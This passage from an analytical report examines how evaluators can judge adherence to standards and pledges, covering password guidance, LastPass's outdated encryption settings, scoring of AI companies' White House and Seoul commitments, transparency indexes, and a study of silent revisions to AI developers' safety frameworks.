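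BIO 1.0 requires passwords to mix character types, and NIST's guidance advises against such a requirement. BIO makes an exception where the minimum length is at least 20 characters, so a Dutch municipality could satisfy both standards only by setting a minimum that long. Failing NIST's standard is therefore close to a by-product of following BIO. The version of BIO that van Driel used dates from 2023, three years after the NIST text in the comparison, so these bodies were not relying on an outdated document.

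An evaluator who knew only NIST's history would have classified all those municipalities as following outdated guidance. Before calling a practice outdated, the evaluator needs to check which issuer the developer answers to and whether that issuer has withdrawn the rule.

Van Driel's work also shows how hard it is to measure change by comparing different studies. Van Driel read public websites' password rules from the pages' code and text, partly because of ethical objections to creating thousands of accounts. Among the sites where this revealed a minimum length, 52% required at least eight characters. Alroomi and Li's figure from 2021 was 25%. Practice may have improved in between, but developers who state a minimum in their site's code have at least thought about having one, and such sites would probably have scored better in 2021 as well.

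### Older editions of the automation levels

Vehicle developers face a similar problem with the levels of driving automation. SAE International first published them in 2014 and issued revised editions in 2016, 2018 and 2021. When California adopted rules for testing driverless cars in early 2018, it incorporated the September 2016 edition by name. SAE released its next edition that June. As long as California's wording stood, a company applying for a permit had to classify its vehicles by the 2016 edition, even if its engineers preferred another.

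A dated citation of this kind refers to the same edition until somebody amends the citing document. An undated one, such as "the current edition of the SAE levels", always refers to the latest edition. Lawmakers have reason to prefer dated citations, because an undated one would let a private body change the law by revising its own document. However, dated citations also keep superseded editions in force.

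In this case the harm was probably slight, because every edition has the same six levels, from 0 to 5. But the 2021 edition added definitions of remote driving and remote assistance, which matter to robotaxi companies because their staff sometimes help a vehicle from a distance. A company working only from the 2016 edition would have had to define these terms itself.

An evaluator could look for this among developers by noting which edition each VSSA on NHTSA's index cites and when the company wrote the document. A 2018 document that cites the 2016 edition may have been up to date when it appeared. The same citation in a 2022 document could mean that the company had missed two revisions or that it was matching California's rules, and only the company could say which.

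### Old settings on old accounts

Trial sign-ups test only the rules for new accounts, so a website can pass every test while customers who joined earlier still have passwords that the current rules would reject.

Sahin and colleagues asked their administrators what they would do about such passwords. Eight said they might force users to choose new ones. Five would consider letting the old passwords "age out", as one put it, as users gradually changed them. That works well if passwords expire every 90 days, because all the old ones are gone within three months. But a website that drops expiry and lengthens its minimum at the same time, as NIST now advises, may keep short passwords for years unless it also forces a one-off change.

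LastPass, a password manager, is the best-documented case in which leaving old settings in place may have done serious harm. It stores each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault opened by a single master password. LastPass's software makes the encryption key by putting the master password through many rounds of a scrambling calculation. Anyone who steals a vault has to repeat every round for each guess, so more rounds make guessing slower.

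LastPass raised the default number of rounds from 1 before 2012 to 500 before 2013, 5,000 before 2018 and then 100,100, which remained the default until it rose to 600,000 after the breach (Palant, 2023, *A year after the disastrous breach, LastPass has not improved*). Palant, who created the ad blocker Adblock Plus, had prompted the 2018 increase by pointing out how fast a graphics card could make guesses. He had also suggested changing the setting for existing accounts, but reported in *LastPass has been breached* (2022) that the company seemed never to have done so.

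These were a company's own defaults, not a published guideline, but any revision that reaches only new customers has the same problem. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, describes how an intruder copied a backup containing customers' vaults in August and September 2022. The ICO confirms that the default at the time was 100,100 rounds.

The cost of guessing rises in proportion to the number of rounds. Palant calculated that one graphics card could test 346,000 passwords a second at 5,000 rounds, which comes to about 17,000 at 100,100:

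346,000 × 5,000 ÷ 100,100 ≈ 17,300

A vault left at 5,000 rounds was therefore about 20 times easier to attack than a new one, and one left at 500 was about 200 times easier. KrebsOnSecurity (2023), a security news site, cites Palant's estimate that one powerful graphics card would need about a year to crack a password of average complexity at 500 rounds. A thief with 200 such cards would need less than two days at 500 rounds and about a year at 100,100.

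Nobody outside LastPass knows how many accounts had old settings. Palant and LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba, agree that some were never updated. Palant thought that the company had failed to update most of the accounts with old settings. Toubba told KrebsOnSecurity that a "small percentage" of customers had corrupted items in their vaults, which stopped the upgrade scripts from finishing, but he gave no number. He had better information than Palant but also more reason to play the problem down.

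The evidence that thieves opened stolen LastPass vaults has grown stronger. By September 2023, several security experts suspected that a series of large cryptocurrency thefts had begun with cracked vaults. In March 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that US federal agents investigating a $150 million theft had reached the same conclusion. Security Affairs' *Feds seized $23 million in crypto stolen using keys from LastPass breaches* quotes the agents' court filing. The agents do not name the password manager, but the breach dates they give match LastPass's. They state that thieves used data from several victims' accounts to steal cryptocurrency.

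The ICO, by contrast, had seen no evidence that anyone had read the contents of a vault in unencrypted form. It fined LastPass £1,228,283 for letting staff reach sensitive company accounts from personal devices and use one master password for work and private accounts. The two positions are compatible because the ICO was investigating how LastPass protected British customers' data, while the US agents were tracing particular thefts.

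The missing evidence is the number of rounds on the vaults that thieves opened. One victim whom KrebsOnSecurity interviewed had joined LastPass nearly a decade earlier, kept the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency account in the vault, and lost more than $3 million. The master password had only eight characters. LastPass had set a 12-character minimum in 2018 but had never made this customer comply. An account of that age would also have started with 5,000 rounds or fewer, though the article does not give the victim's setting.

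Old settings very probably made some of these thefts easier. It is less certain that any one theft depended on them, because a well-equipped thief might have cracked an eight-character password even at 100,100 rounds. The case that old settings were decisive would be much stronger if investigators could show that thieves opened an account still at 1 or 500 rounds.

Feisty Duck's *Password managers and PBKDF2 in the spotlight* describes a similar problem at LastPass's competitor Bitwarden, where the number of rounds was also "frozen in time" when a customer created a vault. After the LastPass breach, Bitwarden raised its default to 350,000 rounds, initially for new accounts only. It raised the default again, to 600,000, when OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security advice, revised its guidance, according to PortSwigger's *Password vault vendor accused of making a hash of encryption*.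 At the time, it was unclear whether existing accounts would also get the increase.

A researcher who opened a Bitwarden account that month would have recorded that the company had responded promptly and fully to OWASP's revision, but customers who had joined years earlier could still have had the old number in their settings. To learn how far such a revision has reached, an evaluator has to recruit people with accounts of different ages or persuade the company to publish how many accounts still use each setting.

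## Scoring AI companies against outside guidance and pledges

Researchers who want to know whether AI companies keep their promises have mostly scored what the companies publish about themselves. Most of the promised work, such as attacking a model before release to find its weaknesses or guarding the files that contain it, happens out of sight. A website's password rules are easier to check, because a researcher can test them by trying to open an account.

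### How a scoring study works

The scorers first break a pledge into yes-or-no questions, called indicators. In one of the 2023 White House commitments, for example, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues, who scored the 16 signatories, split this commitment into four indicators. For all eight commitments they used 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the pledge.

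The scorers then decide what evidence is enough for a yes. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76%, which is not very high for yes-or-no questions, and the whole team of researchers settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the pledge's vague wording.

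Scorers also have to decide how to treat missing evidence. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero both when they found no relevant document and when its documents showed too little. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that scored zero may therefore have broken its promise, or kept it without publishing the evidence.

Suppose a company keeps 24 of the 30 promises but documents only 12 of those. It scores 40%, the same as a company that keeps only 12 and documents them all. A scorer who treated silence as "unknown" would report that the first company kept between 40% and 100% of its promises, which is more accurate but much less useful for comparing companies. Scoring silence as zero also gives companies a reason to publish, and it seems fair to expect some public evidence for a public pledge. But the score measures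 documented conduct, which can differ a good deal from actual conduct.

### What companies could show for their White House pledges

The average company satisfied 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The abstract of the published paper gives the average as 54%, and an earlier version by Wang and colleagues gives 52%.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but 17% fits its company-by-company results. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from insiders.

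The 11 companies may still have guarded their models. A company may reasonably keep its defences private, and some of the signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without helping thieves much.

The scores for labelling AI-made sound and images had the opposite problem. They averaged 92%, partly because eight of the 16 companies made no audio or visual models and received the points anyway. If the scorers had left those eight out of this commitment, the overall average would have been about 50%.

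Early signatories scored much higher than later ones. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the 24-point gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge suited the first group's business better.

Six of the seven early signatories were also the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. Signing early therefore probably had little to do with the high scores, which came from a handful of large AI developers that happened to sign first.

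### Why one set of scores cannot show a change

These figures do not show that the pledge changed what any company did, because nobody scored the companies on the same indicators before they signed. For example, a company that scores 80% today might have scored 78% before signing, while one that scores 45% might have scored 15%. The first would rank higher in the published results, although the second had changed far more.

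Wang and colleagues used an automated search for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, about half a year before the first companies signed the pledge. A company could therefore earn a point for something it had finished before promising to do it. This is reasonable in a study of whether conduct matches a pledge, but it means the scores can't be used as evidence of the pledge's effect. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did.

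Researchers could still build a baseline by applying the same 30 indicators to archived documents from before July 2023. They would need to do the same for similar companies that never signed, because AI companies may have started publishing more about safety whether or not they signed.

The White House also revised the pledge between the two main rounds of signing. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. This tightened the pledge for small developers, which might never beat GPT-4 but would hope to beat their own last model. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model using the same criteria, so their results cannot show whether the new wording made a difference.

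### The frameworks that followed the Seoul summit

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. They promised, among other things, to publish a frontier safety framework. This is much easier to check than a promise to protect children, because you only need to see whether a company has published one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve developers that published a framework and six that promised to but had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, for an adoption rate of 67%. The lists omit IBM and Samsung, which were among the original 16 signatories, and counting both as non-publishers would lower the rate to 60%. The summit also cannot account for all twelve frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023.

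The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, then graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines how much risk it will accept. Each grade runs from 0% to 100%, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%.

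These percentages don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. The researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. Cohere kept its promise to publish a framework, even though the framework scored 8%. Eight companies appear in both studies, and their scores show how much the results depend on each study's criteria.

| Company | Documented White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Quality of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
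|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The order is fairly similar in both columns, so the ranking may be more reliable than any single percentage. But rankings can also differ between assessments. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

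A good framework also doesn't guarantee good conduct. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI is not fully independent, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Because the criteria stay fixed, the researchers can grade a framework again whenever a company rewrites it, but the new grade still wouldn't measure whether the company follows it.

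### An index with three editions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to a before-and-after measure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it three times, most recently in December 2025. Each edition scores what companies disclose about their main AI model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from its training data to its users.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
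|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who compiled the evidence | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The average score rose at first, then fell 17 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that transparency has declined. It probably has in some respects, but the 17-point fall exaggerates the change.

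Part of the drop comes from scoring different companies. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, so they account for about half the drop. Five companies from 2024 also left the index, which complicates the comparison.

The researchers also made some points harder to earn. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have, so a company that published the same sentence in both years could lose the point. Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, companies now had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. Because the changes went in both directions, their net effect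 on scores can't be known without scoring the same documents under both sets of indicators.

The source of the evidence also changed. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of that year's rise in scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own web page, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Mistral was one of two companies that submitted a report in 2024 but left the researchers to gather the information in 2025, which may explain some of the 37-point fall in its score.

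A company's willingness to correspond also affects its score. After Wan and colleagues sent out draft scores in 2025, clarifications and corrections raised the average company's total by almost ten points. A company that assigns a helpful employee to the index will look more transparent than one that doesn't, though publishing its answers also makes it more transparent.

Individual disclosures give a better comparison between years than total scores do. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Changes to the scoring rules cannot explain this loss of information. Comparing scores on the nine unchanged indicators, only for companies that appear in both editions, would show whether such losses were common.

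The index may itself have changed what companies publish. Wan and colleagues report that 8 of 13 companies now disclose how they protect model weights, compared with 5 of the 16 White House signatories at the end of 2024. They credit the index with prompting some of the new disclosures, and they are in a good position to know because they dealt with the companies directly. But most of the apparent improvement must come from comparing different companies. The two sets share only six companies, and four of those had already disclosed something in 2024, so only IBM and Meta could have started disclosing since then.

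### Australia replaces its standard

In September 2024, Australia published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, with ten "guardrails" for organisations that deploy AI. It replaced this on 21 October 2025 with the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which describes itself as the first update of the standard. The new guidance condenses the ten guardrails into six practices, removes what it calls redundant language and addresses developers as well as deployers.

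The new list is four items shorter, but some of the old guardrails remain as steps within broader practices. Contestability and stakeholder engagement now fall under the practice on understanding impacts, so organisations should still give people a way to challenge an AI decision and consult those affected. Data governance is now a step under testing and monitoring. The clearest addition is that developers can now treat the guidance as addressed to them.

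The status of the old standard is somewhat unclear. *Australia launches new AI guidance*, by the law firm White & Case, treats the new guidance as a replacement and calls replacing the standard after only 12 months somewhat surprising. But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) is still online, with a notice that says only that the new guidance "evolves" it. An organisation that built its procedures around the standard's ten guardrails could reasonably wonder whether it needs to do anything.

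Surveys were run before and after the original standard came out, but no such pair exists for its replacement. Each year the research firm Fifth Quadrant surveys people who decide on AI strategy at organisations with at least 20 employees, with sponsorship from the same National AI Centre. Its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) covers 413 organisations surveyed in March and April 2024, about five months before the standard came out. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) covers 418 surveyed in April and May 2025, about seven months after.

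The average score was 44 out of 100 before the standard and 43 after it. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the firm expanded its list of responsible practices from 38 to 45 to match the standard. The scoring is also generous, giving two points for each practice an organisation has implemented and one for each it plans to implement. An organisation that had planned every practice but started none would score 50, which would place it in the second-highest of the survey's four categories, "Implementing".

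The answers about individual practices, which leave out plans, are more informative.

| Practice already in place | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A committee for AI risk or governance | 26% | 33% |
| Best-practice guidelines | 31% | 36% |
| Assessments of the AI systems' impact | 26% | 30% |
| Clear roles with responsibility for AI use | 27% | 25% |
| Safety risk assessments | 37% | 33% |
| Telling staff, customers and others about AI use | 46% | 41% |

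Committees and guidelines became more common, while risk assessments and disclosure became less common. The samples are too small to show that organisations adopted the paperwork and neglected the substance. With about 400 organisations in each year, differences of up to six points can easily arise by chance. Only the rise in committees is larger, and among dozens of practices, one or two differences that large would be expected by chance. The respondents also changed each time, as in the German password surveys. The safest reading is that practice changed little in the standard's first seven months.

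Fifth Quadrant's 2025 survey gives another reason to ask organisations about specific practices and not only about their confidence. In the survey, 58% of organisations were highly confident that they had effective ways for people to control or override their AI systems, but only 23% had implemented specific oversight and control measures.

The 2025 survey can serve as a baseline for judging the October 2025 replacement if a later survey uses the same questions and a similar sample. Fifth Quadrant has since described its index as aligned with the new guidance, which may mean another change to the questions. It has also put a version online for any organisation to complete. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that nearly 250 did so. Those organisations selected themselves, so comparing them with the panel would not show what the new guidance had changed.

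### Who uses NIST's AI framework

There is no reliable count of the organisations that use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework because, as with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, users don't have to register.

Research on AI practice does not show what share of American companies use NIST's framework. Deng and colleagues' review includes 130 studies with participants from the United States, where the framework is presumably most familiar. But the interview studies in the review averaged only 27 participants, far too few to estimate that share.

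A percentage is only worth repeating if a reader can trace it to a named survey and find out who answered, when, and what "use" meant. A figure on a consultant's or software vendor's website that cites only another website doesn't meet this standard, however widely it has been copied. Even when a figure is traceable, the survey question needs checking. In the 2024 Australian survey, Fifth Quadrant asked about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that was then only months old. It found that 68% of respondents had heard of the standard, and 95% of those said their organisation intended to implement it in at least part of the business. That would be about 65% of all the organisations surveyed, at a time when only 26% had a committee for AI risk. A similar question about NIST's framework would probably produce a similarly high figure.

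Here too, a better survey would ask for dated evidence of use, such as a document that maps the organisation's procedures to the framework's four functions. The survey would be most useful before NIST publishes the pending revision, while version 1.0 is the only version anyone can use.

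## Tracking the safety policies AI companies write for themselves

In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of safety tests on its AI models three days after the deadline set by its own safety policy. It then brought its testing schedule back into compliance by revising the policy to extend the interval between tests from three months to six. The company said the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

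Anthropic (2026) describes this shortfall and three others from the same review on its policy's version-history page. In one of the others, staff had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the company began tracking such gaps. In the other two, it again amended or clarified the policy, so a change of wording was part of the remedy for three of the four. That isn't necessarily bad, since a hurried test that underestimates a model may be worse than a careful one a few days late. But anyone who compared only the new policy with the company's later conduct would have found that the two agreed, and might have credited the policy for it.

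AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so they can revise a policy to fit what they already do. A new version alone therefore doesn't show that the policy changed a company's conduct. An evaluator also needs to know when each changed. If a company promises a safeguard and then builds it, the promise may have had an effect. If it relaxes a promise just after missing it, or just before it falls due, it probably changed the policy to fit its conduct.

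### Counting the changes a company leaves out

Most readers learn what is in a new version of a safety framework from the company's own announcement or changelog. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much those accounts leave out. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve AI developers' frameworks and each company's account of each revision. Seven companies had published at least two versions, for a total of 19 revisions, and Zhu traced 12 of those revisions commitment by commitment.

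A commitment here is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". Zhu recorded 710 commitments and noted whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result.

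Zhu then classified each change by what a reader would learn from the company's account alone. A change is "announced" if the reader would know how the commitment had changed, including in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. Zhu coded this change as partially announced because the changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" without indicating whether the reviews became more or less frequent.

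The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In Anthropic's rewrite from version 2.2 to 3.0, Zhu found 86 material changes, of which the company had announced 28, partially announced 31 and left 27 silent:

Strict: (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 67%

Lenient: 27 ÷ 86 = 31%

One of the 27 changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A partially announced change concerned the timing of risk assessments. Anthropic had promised a full assessment whenever a model's effective computing power grew fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements. It announced the new schedule of a report every three to six months but did not mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

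Companies gave an account of what changed for eight of the 12 traced revisions. In those eight accounts, they left out 64% of the 392 material changes by the strict test and 30% by the lenient one.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
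| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 edition (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

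The other four revisions are all xAI's, and they have no rate because Zhu found no account of any of them. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would make the strict rate for all twelve revisions 71%.

Zhu also excluded five revisions from the main figures because Anthropic had published a redline for each, a marked-up copy showing every edit. These count as having no silent changes. As a check, Zhu separately traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the redline marked all five material changes. Going by Anthropic's two written summaries alone, two of the five would have been silent by the strict test.

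Long explanations still left many changes silent. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet two-thirds of the changes were silent by the strict test. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes silent, but eight revisions are too few to establish this.

### Weakened, strengthened and added

Zhu's most quotable finding is that 75% of changes weakened the policy. This figure covers the 306 material changes to commitments that already existed, of which companies weakened, removed or relocated 230. It leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, the share falls to about 48%:

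230 ÷ (306 + 173) = 48%

The 75% figure is better for judging how existing promises fare when companies revise them. The 48% figure is fairer for judging the overall balance of the edits, but it depends heavily on Meta, which added 57 commitments in one rewrite. Without Meta, it would be 55%. Both figures give every commitment the same weight, so dropping a promise to stop training and adding a promise to publish a list would cancel out.

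Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the strict test, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu thinks this fits the theory behind ceremonial adoption, in which organisations display one thing to outsiders and do another, but does not infer an intent to conceal. Changelog writers may be more eager to mention what they have added.

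The gap almost disappears on the lenient test (33% and 30%). Companies therefore alluded to changes that weakened their policies about as often as to changes that strengthened them, but they were vaguer about the weakening ones. For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds had been AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In its 2025 revision, DeepMind removed the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

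Zhu's coding could also explain part of the gap. Zhu coded a commitment as weakened when it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, so a company that announced only the stricter change would appear to have hidden a weakening.

### How far to rely on the figures

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. The checks therefore show that Claude applies the rules similarly across runs and versions, but they are weaker evidence that the rules capture what a human reader would notice.

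The hardest judgement was whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. Agreement between the final codes and those of each of two other Claude models was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate deserves more confidence than the lenient rate because it fell only from 67% to 64% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

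The rates also depend on what is counted. Counting sections of a document instead of single commitments gives a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%, because a company may mention one change in a section and omit five others. Without a similar study of standards in another field, such as aviation or banking, nobody can tell whether 64% is unusually high.

Zhu's study measures the text of companies' policies, not their conduct. A company may quietly weaken a promise without changing what it does, or break a promise that remains in its policy unchanged. Evaluators can use the silent revision rate to judge how far to trust a changelog, and the individual changes to decide which conduct to examine.

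### Similar changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. In version 2 (April 2025), it kept only a clause on outside evaluation that it could apply at its discretion, and it did not list this change among the twelve items in the changelog. Outside testers could compare the access they had before and after that date to see whether it changed.

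OpenAI was more open about another loosening, announcing that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a related provision that lets it consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

Meta reported in its 2026 changelog that it had changed the measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." The practical difference may be modest, because the old text already instructed staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new text allows release only if safeguards have done so. Zhu counts the change as an announced weakening, which seems right for the wording. The change could affect what Meta does only once its tests place a model in the high-risk category.

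xAI replaced a number with a judgement. Its December 2025 framework set a condition for deploying a model, which was that it should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026 the company substituted a general criterion for acceptable risk. An outsider could have run the test and checked the old condition, but can't do the same with the new one.

Companies sometimes edit a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label, mostly to fix typos or links. In March 2025, however, Meta kept the version number 1.1 but narrowed the framework's scope so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones available.

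### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to 3.4

Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), more often than any other company in Zhu's collection. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Ties safeguards to capability levels; promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | First version |
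| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; less detail on required tests and safeguards; new threshold for AI research ability | Loosening and adding |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Mostly adding |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Loosening |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of competitors; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap of goals | Loosening and adding |
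| 3.1 | April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; states that the company remains free to pause | Mostly clarification, according to Anthropic; Zhu counted four weakenings and one addition |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Adding |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Direction unclear from the changelog |
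| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; fewer staff must receive unredacted Risk Reports; redactions must be disclosed | Loosening and adding |

The original policy relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a given capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay releasing them if its ability to build them grew faster than its ability to protect them.

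Anthropic had begun to soften that promise well before 2026. In version 2.0 it wrote that if it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until it could. In the changelog, Anthropic described the update as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but Zhu classifies the change as a silent weakening. In version 2.2 Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model turned out to need ASL-3 security that was not yet in place.

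Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause, which in version 1.0 applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

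Since version 3.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to at least its existing ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic will delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

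In exchange, it promised a public Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

### The company's reasons

When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards needed at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which describes the highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

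Anthropic had considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes comments to *Time* by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

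Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, argues that the old version gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have led to very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. He also argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments well, so a company may bind itself to the wrong thing, and that ambitious goals are therefore the better tool. He acknowledges that moving away from the implied promise to pause is the biggest change in the new version.

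### How outsiders judged the rewrite

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the new policy and ended with a more favourable one. They worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking the old promise would at least have caused a public outcry. But they had already doubted that the company would really pause, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly rather than maintain one it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, although Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

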